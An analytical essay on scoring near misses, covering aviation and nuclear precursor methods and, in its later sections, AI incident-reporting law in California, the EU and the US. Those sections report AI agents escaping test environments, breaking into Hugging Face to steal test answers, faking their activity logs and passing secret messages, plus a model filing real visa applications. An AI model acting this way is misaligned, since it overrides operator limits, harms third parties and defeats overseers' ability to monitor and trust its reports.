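An X3 therefore has a value of 1,000 and an X9 a value of 0.001. Events with no likelihood of an accident get the letter A and a value of 0, whereas under ERC they get a value of 1.

The letter measures potential harm, and the digit measures how close the event came to an accident. The numerical value combines the two, so it doesn't show closeness on its own. X2, M1 and I0 all have a value of 10,000, although only I0 is an accident that happened.

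Mixing them does correct a weakness in the older labels. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) quotes an EASA example in which two aircraft that pass very close in flight officially count as a "serious incident", while a ground vehicle that hits and substantially damages an aircraft counts as an "accident". EASA considered the near miss the riskier event.

The published values also put the near miss above the vehicle collision. If luck alone kept two large airliners apart, the near miss is an X1 and scores 100,000. The vehicle collision scores 1,000 if the analyst uses the table's entry for ground damage with no possible deaths, or 10,000 if they use the definition of severity I, which includes substantial damage.

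### Who must use the scheme

Article 7 of the EU's 2014 law on occurrence reporting, *Quality and content of occurrence reports*, requires stored reports to include a risk classification, which the authority reviews, amends if necessary and endorses. Since January 1, 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required national aviation authorities and EASA to use the European risk classification scheme for this step. The requirement applies to the reports in their databases, however minor the event.

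Airlines can keep using ERC. If an airline used the standard four-by-four matrix, the authority converts its rating using a procedure in the 2021 regulation. ERC has four levels of barrier effectiveness and the European scheme has ten, so a converted rating is only as detailed as the original. The regulation also required each member state to report on its use of the scheme by March 31, 2026, and every five years after that.

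Neither regulation sets a penalty for a high score, and the 2014 law separately protects people who report. The colors are optional and are meant to help authorities decide how urgently to act. *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation by an EASA risk manager (Pelchen-Medwed, 2023), suggests that accident investigators could also look at red and high yellow scores first, so that they don't overlook serious incidents in a large volume of reports.

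### One runway event under both schemes

The following event is invented, but similar events occur. At night, an airliner with 150 passengers starts its takeoff. The crew of a cargo aircraft has misread its taxi route and crosses the runway ahead. An alarm sounds in the control tower, the controller cancels the takeoff, and the airliner stops 400 meters short. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

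Under ERC, the most credible accident is a high-speed collision, which is catastrophic. The analyst ignores the failed taxi procedure and considers the barriers that remained: the alarm, the controller, the airliner's brakes, and the chance that one of the crews would see the other aircraft. One analyst might rate these barriers "limited", for a score of 102. Another might point out that it was dark and neither crew had seen the other, and choose "minimal", for 502.

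Under the European scheme, the key risk area is collision on a runway and the severity is X. The warning system stopped the event, so its weight of 3 counts. The low-energy barrier doesn't apply. If the analyst assumes that late recovery and protections both remained, at a weight of 1 each, the sum is 5, which converts to 3, and the event is a yellow X3. If the analyst instead decides that nothing would have protected the passengers once late recovery had failed, the sum is 4 and the event becomes a red X2.

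Now change the story so that the alarm stays silent and nobody notices the mistake. The cargo aircraft happens to clear the runway while the airliner is still 400 meters away. Luck is the only barrier left. The four possible results compare as follows:

| Version of the event | ERC | European scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm works, more favorable judgment | 102 | X3, worth 1,000 |
| Alarm works, less favorable judgment | 502 | X2, worth 10,000 |
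| Only luck prevents a collision | 2,500 | X1, worth 100,000 |
| The aircraft collide and more than 100 people could die | 2,500 | X0, worth 1,000,000 |

Both schemes score an event higher when luck prevented the collision than when the alarm worked. ERC scores the lucky escape the same as an actual collision, while the European scheme scores it at a tenth of one. With a working alarm, the event scores 4 to 20 percent of a collision under ERC, but only 0.1 to 1 percent under the European scheme. The scores make sense as rankings within each scheme, but they can't be read directly as the chance of a crash.

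The European scheme makes it easier to see why analysts disagree. Two people who score an event X3 and X2 can compare their barrier lists and see where they disagree about protections, whereas scores of 102 and 502 show only that one person thought the barriers were weaker.

### Measuring distance and time

Analysts can also measure how close two aircraft came without considering barriers. Controllers keep aircraft apart by minimum distances, commonly 1,000 feet vertically or, under radar, three to five nautical miles horizontally. If two aircraft come closer than that, radar data show by how much, and analysts using the same data should get nearly the same answer.

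Distance alone can be misleading because it leaves out speed. Two jets five nautical miles apart would meet in 20 seconds if they were approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots, but in ten minutes if one were catching up with the other at 30 knots. The collision-avoidance equipment on airliners therefore relies largely on time. It divides the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, and tells the pilots to climb or descend when the result falls to roughly 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude.

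ICAO sorts runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when they shouldn't be, into five categories. In category A, the parties narrowly avoided a collision. In B, there was a significant potential for a collision, in C there was ample time or distance to avoid one, and in D there was no immediate effect on safety. Category E is for cases with too little or conflicting information. SKYbrary's *Runway Incursion Severity Risk Calculator* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes a free tool developed for ICAO to make these ratings more consistent. The ratings still require some judgment because they depend on factors such as visibility and available reaction time as well as distance.

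Computers can calculate physical measures for every recorded flight, even when nobody files a report. Such records existed for the airspace near Washington's Reagan Airport before the midair collision there in January 2025. But these measures can't distinguish protection from luck. The smallest gap was 400 meters in both collision-free versions of the runway event, although a controller had intervened in one and nobody knew there was a problem in the other.

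The *Risk Analysis Tool* from Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organization, combines physical measures with a judgment about barriers. Investigators use it for runway incursions and for cases where aircraft came closer together than the minimum distance allowed. One part of the score covers the encounter in the air, and another covers the procedures, equipment and people of the air traffic system. The developers estimated that an investigator needs about a day and a half to learn the tool.

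### A nuclear scale for weakened defenses

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from level 1 to level 7. An event can rate above zero even if no radiation escaped, because one of the scale's three criteria is how far the plant's defenses were weakened. For reactors, analysts consider how often the initiating event is expected and how much of the necessary safety equipment was available. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain disabled safety systems but released no radiation, and it rated level 3, a near accident. A 2006 failure in the emergency power supply at Forsmark in Sweden rated level 2. Level 3 is the highest rating for weakened defenses alone, and the events IAEA classes as accidents start at level 4, so a near miss always rates below an accident. The European aviation scheme has no such limit,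 and an X1 near miss scores ten times as much as an accident with one death.

### How much judgment the numbers hide

The main criticism of barrier scoring is that it presents judgments as numbers. The European regulation doesn't explain why design has a weight of 5 and a warning system 3, and it gives no failure rates for either, but its numerical values imply some. Two points of weight usually change the score by one step, which changes the numerical value by a factor of ten. A weight of 2 therefore implies that a barrier fails about one time in ten. A weight of 1 implies about one time in three, a weight of 3 about one in 30, and a weight of 5 about one in 300.

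These rates may be reasonable on average, but the scheme applies the same rates to every aircraft and airport. A European aviation analyst has to count a damaged barrier in full or not at all, whereas an NRC analyst can adjust the figure for the damage.

This makes some scores very sensitive to missing information, and the score doesn't show that it rests on an assumption. Suppose the controller in the runway event had noticed the cargo aircraft without any alarm, and nobody later checked whether the alarm was working. Situational awareness is then the stopping barrier. If the analyst assumes that the warning system and both later barriers remained, the sum is 7 and the event is an X4. If the analyst assumes the warning system had failed, the sum is 4 and the event is an X2, which is weighted 100 times as heavily.

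Adding the weights also treats the barriers as independent. In the runway event, a controller too busy to notice the cargo aircraft might also be slow to react to the alarm, so the two barriers together would be weaker than their weights imply. The NRC's analysts have the same problem, but they can correct for it with data on common-cause failures.

Grids are also coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that when the bands on both axes of a matrix go up in powers of ten, the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell. In the European scheme, 101 possible deaths and 500 both get an X.

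ICAO's specialists raised a different objection in 2026. They think ERC treats accidents as linear, with one failure following another, and they describe a case that doesn't fit. On two flights two years apart, both engines of an airliner shut down during the landing roll, and the crew could not restart them. No part had failed and the pilots had broken no rule. A system meant to prevent dangerous combinations of engine thrust had worked as designed and shut both engines down. An analyst listing barriers would normally count that system as protection rather than as a cause of the event.

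Defenders of the method reply that an analyst scoring a past event has less to guess. ICAO argued in its 2024 guidance that nobody has to estimate the likelihood of an event that has already happened. The analyst also knows which aircraft were involved, who noticed the danger and whether an alarm sounded, much of which would be uncertain in an ordinary risk matrix assessment. ICAO accepted that judging the remaining barriers is subjective, but considered experts' judgments of them far less subjective than a typical risk matrix assessment.

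The reply is convincing about the facts of the event but doesn't settle what would have happened next. Analysts still have to guess whether a pilot would have seen the cargo aircraft in time, and in the runway example that kind of guess moved the score from yellow to red. ICAO's guidance includes no figures on how often analysts agree. ICAO wrote in 2026 that different users of any such method "will inevitably reach different conclusions", and suggested that complete agreement might be a sign of groupthink.

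Some disagreement is tolerable when a score only decides which reports an investigator reads first. It matters much more if crossing a fixed threshold leads to a formal decision about a company. An analyst would then at least have to publish the barrier list, mark its assumptions, and show whether changing any of those assumptions would move the event across the threshold.

Other industries can't use the aviation grid as it is. ICAO notes that the working group designed ERC only for aviation, and that even an aviation organization such as a maintenance company needs a barrier model for its own work before it can use the method.

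## How scores are added up, and what they say about future accidents

A closeness score describes a single event. Regulators also want to know how often to expect an accident, and whether an industry is getting safer. The simplest way to estimate an accident rate is to add the scores up:

estimated accident rate = sum of the conditional probabilities of all observed precursors ÷ years of operation

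Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. An ordinary PRA adds up all the accident sequences its analysts can think of, weighting each by how often its starting condition is expected to occur. Precursors need no such weights, because common conditions already appear more often in the historical record than rare ones.

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, or 1,000 reactor-years, and analysts find 40 precursors that each score 10⁻⁵ and one that scores 2×10⁻³. The scores add up to 2.4×10⁻³, so the estimated accident rate is 2.4×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, and the large event accounts for 83 percent of it.

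The first precursor reports used this estimator. According to Sattison, the 169 precursors of 1969 to 1979 gave a rate of 2.3×10⁻³ per reactor-year, or about one damaged core every 430 reactor-years. The precursors of 1980 and 1981 gave a rate 14 times lower, 1.6×10⁻⁴. Some of that fall was probably real, because plants had made many changes after Three Mile Island. But Sattison warns against inferring overall risk trends from the program's reports, because the selection criteria and the risk models kept changing. Wheatley and colleagues more confidently attribute a large fall in the estimated rate after 1979 to retrofits and learning.

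The NRC now publishes a yearly version called the *ASP index*. Analysts add up the year's scores and divide the total by that year's reactor-years. A long-lasting fault counts in more than one year. In an example from the NRC's report on 2017, a fault with a ΔCDP of 5×10⁻⁶ had existed since September 2007 and was found in June 2011. The index includes 5×10⁻⁶ in each year from 2008 to 2011.

This captures risk that the individual scores leave out, but it also lets the index for a past year rise when someone finds an old fault. The figures for the latest years are therefore always incomplete, and those years may look safer than they were. The effect could be sizable, because many faults go undiscovered for a decade or longer.

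### Two events out of 74

Only two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 scored 10⁻⁴ or more. Both were losses of outside power, and Hunter reports that together they account for about 65 percent of the total risk. The NRC found 295 precursors from 1998 to 2017, and the Davis-Besse event of 2002 accounted for about 21 percent of their total risk.

Small scores hardly affect the total. In 1987, 30 of the 63 precursors scored below 10⁻⁶ and together added less than 3×10⁻⁵, while the ten largest added at least 10⁻³. The estimate of an industry's accident rate therefore depends mostly on whether analysts found all of the few high-scoring events and how well they scored them.

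To look for trends, the NRC fits a curve to the number of precursors per reactor-year. NRC's *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance* gives the model as

ln(λ) = α + βt

where λ is the rate of precursors, t is the year and β shows how fast the rate is rising or falling. The staff fit the same kind of curve to the index. They call a trend statistically significant if a change at least that large would turn up by chance no more than about 5 percent of the time when the true rate was constant.

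Hunter found no significant trend for 2015 to 2024 in the rate of all precursors (p = 0.6) or in the index (p = 0.7). Of the nine groups he tested, only precursors at boiling-water reactors showed a trend, a decrease (p = 0.05). If the nine tests were independent and nothing had really changed, the chance of at least one such result would be about 37 percent. The groups overlap, so the exact figure is different, but one borderline result among nine is weak evidence of a real decrease.

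A few large events can also make a trend appear and then reverse it. Between 2010 and 2012, American plants had seven precursors that scored 10⁻⁴ or more. In both 2012 and 2013, the NRC found a significant increase in the rate of such events over the previous ten years. No more occurred through 2017, and the increase was no longer significant. By then the same seven events were near the start of the ten-year window, and they largely caused a significant decrease in the index.

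Hunter takes the lack of increasing trends as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. There are too few events to support much confidence in that conclusion. If the true rate of precursors had risen steadily to double its starting level between 2015 and 2024, a test on about 74 events would have had only an even chance of detecting the increase. The test is nearly useless for the large events that account for most of the risk, because even if their underlying rate were four per decade instead of two, there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer in a decade.

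Staff can still notice patterns that a statistical test misses. Hunter points out that 16 precursors in the last three years involved failures of emergency diesel generators, which equals the program's highest count for any three-year period. The ten-year trend for these failures was not significant (p = 0.2), but a plant manager would be unwise to wait for significance before checking the generators.

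### Counting the same accident twice

The summed estimator has a second problem, which more data would not fix. Suppose an accident happens only if event A occurs while barrier B is unavailable. A occurs 0.1 times a year, and B is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently of A. The true accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

An analyst scores each occurrence of A at 0.01, the conditional probability that B is unavailable. On average, these scores add up to 0.001 per year, which is the true rate. The analyst also scores each outage of B as a degraded condition. B is out for a total of 3.65 days a year, and the chance that A occurs in that time is about 0.001. Together, the two sets of scores add up to 0.002 per year, twice the true rate.

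Each set is a valid estimate of the same risk, so adding them is a mistake. Subtracting the ordinary risk, as analysts do to get a ΔCDP, barely helps, because it only lowers the outage total from 0.001 to 0.00099.

Counting accidents as well makes the overestimate larger. When A occurs during an outage of B, the analyst might record the accident with a probability of 1. This happens 0.001 times a year, so it adds another 0.001 and brings the total to three times the true rate. Wheatley and colleagues object to the conditional probability of 1 that the NRC's report gave Three Mile Island. They argue that the stuck valve could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have damaged the core.

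The error grows with the number of conditions an accident requires. If an accident requires three independent conditions, analysts could score each condition alone, each overlapping pair, and the accident itself. Each of these seven combinations contributes the true rate on average, so the sum is seven times too high. For *n* conditions the factor is 2ⁿ − 1. A short record usually contains none of the rarer combinations, so its total is usually lower than this average.

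When a reactor shuts down with degraded equipment, the NRC keeps only the higher score, which stops analysts from counting one event twice. This rule doesn't solve the problem here, because A and the outage of B are separate events, perhaps years apart.

One remedy is to count each accident sequence at only one point. Analysts could score only the occurrences of A and use the records of B's outages to estimate the 1 percent. But A occurs only once a decade, so the total would be zero in nine years out of ten. Scoring only the outages would give a steadier total, but analysts would need a good estimate of A's frequency from another source.

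Wheatley and colleagues' derivation avoids double counting in theory because it ties each sequence to one starting condition. They acknowledge that real precursors are not so neatly defined, and call for a more rigorous definition.

Researchers noticed early on that the sums could be misleading. The NRC's report on the 1980 and 1981 events has separate sections on possible overestimation and underestimation. *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (2017), a review of the program's methods, cites Rubenstein's 1985 paper "Core Damage Overestimation". It also cites Cooke and Goossens (1990) on precursor methods for European industry, Bier (1993) on statistical methods for estimating rare events from precursors, and Abramson (1994) on precursor estimates of core damage frequency.

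### Why the NRC prefers rankings and trends

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gradually stopped using the sum as an estimate of the accident rate. Its reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average core damage rate and instead showed how many precursors fell into each range of scores. In a paper to its commissioners, the NRC (1998) still compared the index with the core damage rates in plants' own risk assessments. Twenty years later, the NRC had dropped the comparison because it was "widely deemed to be inappropriate". The NRC now says the program's purpose is to identify, document and rank events.

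Rankings avoid the problem because they don't require adding the scores, but trends avoid it only if the amount of double counting stays the same. If inspectors in the example above began to record outages of B that they had previously missed, the index could double even though the plants were as safe as before.

The way the NRC finds precursors has changed. In 2016, inspection findings accounted for 69 percent of the previous decade's precursors, and by 2024 that share had fallen to 51 percent. The change may not have distorted the trend, but it shows why Sattison wanted any precursor program to include a way to tell real progress from changes in the program itself.

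According to the NRC, the program's results feed into safety measures in its budget request to Congress. One of these measures was once to have no more than one significant adverse trend in industry safety performance. Under a measure like this, an agency gets credit when a test finds no adverse trend, even if the test had little chance of finding one.

### Have the scores predicted accidents?

A proper test would fix the scores at some date, then check whether high totals for a plant or period were followed by more accidents. Nobody seems to have published such a test for core damage, and the American record could hardly support one.

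Wheatley and colleagues estimate a core damage rate of 0.6×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for American plants since 1980, based on precursors over 3,440 reactor-years. At that rate, about 0.2 accidents would be expected over the period, and none occurred. The chance of seeing no accident would still have been 54 percent if the true rate were three times higher, and 13 percent if it were ten times higher.

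Analysts calculated the high scores for the 1977 event at Davis-Besse and the 1978 event at Three Mile Island after the 1979 accident, when they already knew what to look for, so the scores don't count as successful warnings.

Wheatley and colleagues also estimated rates for four groups of countries and separated out the contributions of the major accidents. Multiplying the rates without those contributions by the years of operation gives the number of accidents implied by the other precursors.

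| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents implied by other precursors | Core damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| North and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 reactors in one accident (Fukushima) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Chernobyl) |

The total is about 3.2 implied accidents, compared with three actual accidents that damaged five reactors. The closeness is encouraging, but the total isn't a prediction, because the precursors come from the same years as the accidents. The scores for events outside the United States are also very rough, since the researchers converted them from ratings on the international nuclear event scale. A total half or twice as large would also have fitted the record.

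The result for Japan also depends heavily on what counts as one event. With 0.4 accidents expected, counting the three damaged reactors separately looks like a serious failure of the method, while counting the tsunami as one accident looks like ordinary bad luck. An expected number of 0.4 means there was about a one-in-three chance of at least one accident.

A less demanding test is whether a plant's past precursors predict its later ones. Two plants in the NRC's records show that the past count can be a poor guide. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had 23 precursors by 2017, the most of any single-reactor plant, but only four of them came in the last 20 years. South Texas had one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then three in 2024. A fair test would have to cover every plant.

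*Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) describes an experiment that used AI to estimate how danger builds up before an accident, based on 90 accident reports from the US Chemical Safety Board. One model extracted the warning signs from the week before each accident. Another received them one at a time and estimated the chance of a major accident. Its estimate rose by an average of 8 percentage points with each new sign.

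But all 90 cases ended in an accident, so the experiment included none where similar warning signs were not followed by one. A model that raised its estimates for any list of problems would have produced the same pattern. The researchers checked the estimates against their own judgments on ten other cases, but the model's agreement with two specialists doesn't show that the model or the specialists were right.

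### The close encounters near Reagan Airport

The strongest case for adding up near misses comes from aviation. On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined records of earlier flights.

In a preliminary report that March, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. There were 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings in that period, so the 15,214 encounters came to about one for every 62 takeoffs and landings, or 13 a day. The 85 closest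 encounters averaged about two a month.

Most of the 15,214 encounters probably seemed unremarkable to the people involved. Controllers at the airport routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airplanes by sight, and a pilot who could see the other aircraft might pass fairly close on purpose. An analyst could reasonably have given any one such encounter a low score.

Adding up even low scores would have given a worrying total. If, for illustration, each of the 85 closest encounters had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a collision, the total would be 0.085 expected collisions over 39 months, or about one every 38 years at a single airport. At one in 100, it would be about one every four years. The true probability is unknown, but an official could have seen without it that the helicopter route deserved review.

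In its final findings, in January 2026, the NTSB placed much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control. The FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had not regularly reviewed the route or the available data. The NTSB also criticized the heavy reliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight. In its preliminary report, it had calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass as little as 75 feet below an airplane on approach.

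The information needed to spot the danger existed before the accident, but nobody with the power to move the route had put it together and acted on it. Using Event Risk Classification to score each encounter would not have solved this on its own.

The case looks stronger in hindsight than it is, though, because the count comes from an airport that had a collision. Testing how well such counts predict accidents would require the same figures for other airports with busy helicopter traffic, including those that had no accidents.

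### What another industry would have to count

Any industry that adds up closeness scores needs a measure of *operating exposure*, meaning the amount of activity that could have produced an event. The NRC uses reactor-years, and an airport can use flights. Without such a measure, an increase in activity looks like an increase in danger. If a company reports 10 events one year and 20 the next, but its systems did five times as much work, the rate fell by 60 percent. For AI agents, the measure might be hours of operation or the number of tasks, and the choice could determine whether the rate appears to rise or fall.

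The industry also needs a rule for counting events with a common cause. In 2024, one diesel generator fault at the Susquehanna plant counted as two precursors because it affected both reactors. That makes sense for estimating how many cores might be damaged. But the NRC's trend test treats precursors as independent, so a single storm that hits several reactors can look like a run of separate failures. Of the 26 precursors from losses of outside power between 2008 and 2017, 11 were at sites where every reactor lost power.

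Merging related events into one entry would create a different problem, since the 85 closest encounters near Reagan Airport would have appeared as a single hazard. A better rule is to keep a separate entry for each event and link those with the same cause. Analysts can then count events to estimate a rate, count causes to test for a trend, and see how often each cause recurs. Anyone writing rules for grouping reports of AI events will face the same choice.

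Finally, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that a rate has doubled between two equal periods, analysts need about 25 independent events in the first period and 50 in the second. An industry with dozens of minor precursors a year could collect that many fairly soon. If events as severe as the two that dominated the NRC's last decade continued at two per decade, the first period alone would take 125 years.

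## Which no-harm AI events are reported now

The NRC can score near misses because federal rules require nuclear plants to report them. Developers of frontier AI have far fewer reporting duties. As of December 2026, California and the European Union require them to report certain incidents, but nearly all of these requirements apply only when injury or damage has actually occurred.

During an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Nobody was injured, but the event was not strictly harmless because the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that California officials did not consider the event reportable under state law. OpenAI told the EU's regulator about it, though lawyers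 disagree about whether the company had to.

### Four triggers in California, one of them without harm

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

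- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

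The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

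Only the deception trigger can be met without harm. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until it led to injury or death, however capable the model was. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already qualify as critical safety incidents.

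On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The intrusion clearly doesn't meet the three harm triggers, but it comes closer to meeting the deception trigger. Outside investigators found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Officials could still reasonably doubt that the faked logs demonstrated a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Settling that doubt would require judging how close the event came to such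 harm, and the law provides no method for doing so. The investigators also published their findings only after the hearing.

Even if developers reported more, outsiders could not score the events. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the yearly summaries that start in January 2027 will be anonymized and aggregated. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but these are confidential too and don't describe individual events. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

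SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Gavin Newsom's office still defends SB 53 as a law that the state can update as threats change.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The paper describes the definition of an incident in both laws as essentially California's, which would make deception the only no-harm trigger in those states too. Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met that definition.

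### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, which enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it leads to death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Breaches of fundamental rights are a partial exception to the harm requirement, because they can occur without physical injury or damage.

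The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which are covered by a different part of the Act, notes that the Act doesn't define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough. A wrong medical analysis therefore counts as a serious incident if a doctor relies on it and a patient is harmed, but not if the patient is unharmed.

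The EU also has a Code of Practice that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to track, document and report serious incidents over a model's whole life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code therefore covers training and testing, where many agent escapes happen, but only for serious incidents.

| Law | Triggers without harm | Triggers that need harm | Deadline |
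|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to subvert controls, with materially increased catastrophic risk | Weight theft or tampering; loss of control; a catastrophic risk that materializes | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially as in California | Essentially as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Partly: breaches of fundamental rights law | Death or serious harm to health; disrupted infrastructure; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |

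Fischer and Presta think the EU definition arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty already affects which reports the AI Office receives. OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

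*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. But in the latest account, from December 6, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January, and it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

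The AI Act exempts research, which is an obstacle because both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October.

California has gone further than the EU, without using its reporting rule. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the intrusion and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 16 he sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). So a state can act on an event that its reporting law doesn't cover, but it has to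 learn of the event first. In this case, OpenAI had published it.

### What Washington asks for

No federal law clearly requires developers to report an AI agent's escape, but the federal government began asking for such reports in October 2026. That month Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had instructions to fill in a practice form, but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. In response, the White House's AI task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

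The next day, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. Its central term is "control incident", which means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share both kinds of event with the three agencies.

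These definitions come closer to what scoring needs than any of the state or EU triggers, but they measure nearness to a control incident rather than to a catastrophe. If a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test environment, that is a control near miss. If the agent gets out but does no damage, that is a control incident, though it would still be a near miss for a catastrophe. An analyst who mixed the two meanings of "near miss" could easily count a blocked attempt and an actual escape as the same kind of event.

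Developers who followed the practices would also produce much of the evidence an analyst needs. They would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. An NRC analyst gets similar material from a plant's event report and its follow-up, but the plant must file the report.

Safeguard bypasses by users mostly fall outside all of these rules. An example is a user who talks a model into giving detailed advice on making a nerve agent and then does nothing with it. California's deception trigger applies when a model deceives its developer, the EU's definition requires harm, and the federal practices exclude events caused mainly by someone directing the model to misbehave. Hoefer reports that the task force is also interested in these bypasses, so Michael's process may eventually cover them.

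### A trial of eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested whether a better set of criteria would catch the incidents that matter. They drew on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields to build a sequence of eight questions:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the event in an excluded domain, such as military use?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a loss of developer control?
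4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that analysts should assess them together?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognized category, and was it severe?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A yes to the third question leads to escalation, even if no one has been hurt. Under that rule, the Hugging Face intrusion would presumably have been escalated as a loss of developer control.

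The researchers worked through ten incidents, considering what evidence would have been available to answer each question. They then varied the details to see when the outcome changed. Five incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

Two of the ten were near misses. In one, security researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was low, at 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the exposure. This event became an alert because of the eighth question. The other, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, became a discard. The authorities stopped the plot, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology.

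Neither outcome measures how close the event came to a disaster. An exposure with one barrier left and another with five would both be alerts if each revealed a failure affecting other systems. Discarding an event also loses information. An analyst computing a score could instead keep the ricin case, give AI's involvement a low probability, and revise that figure if investigators learned more.

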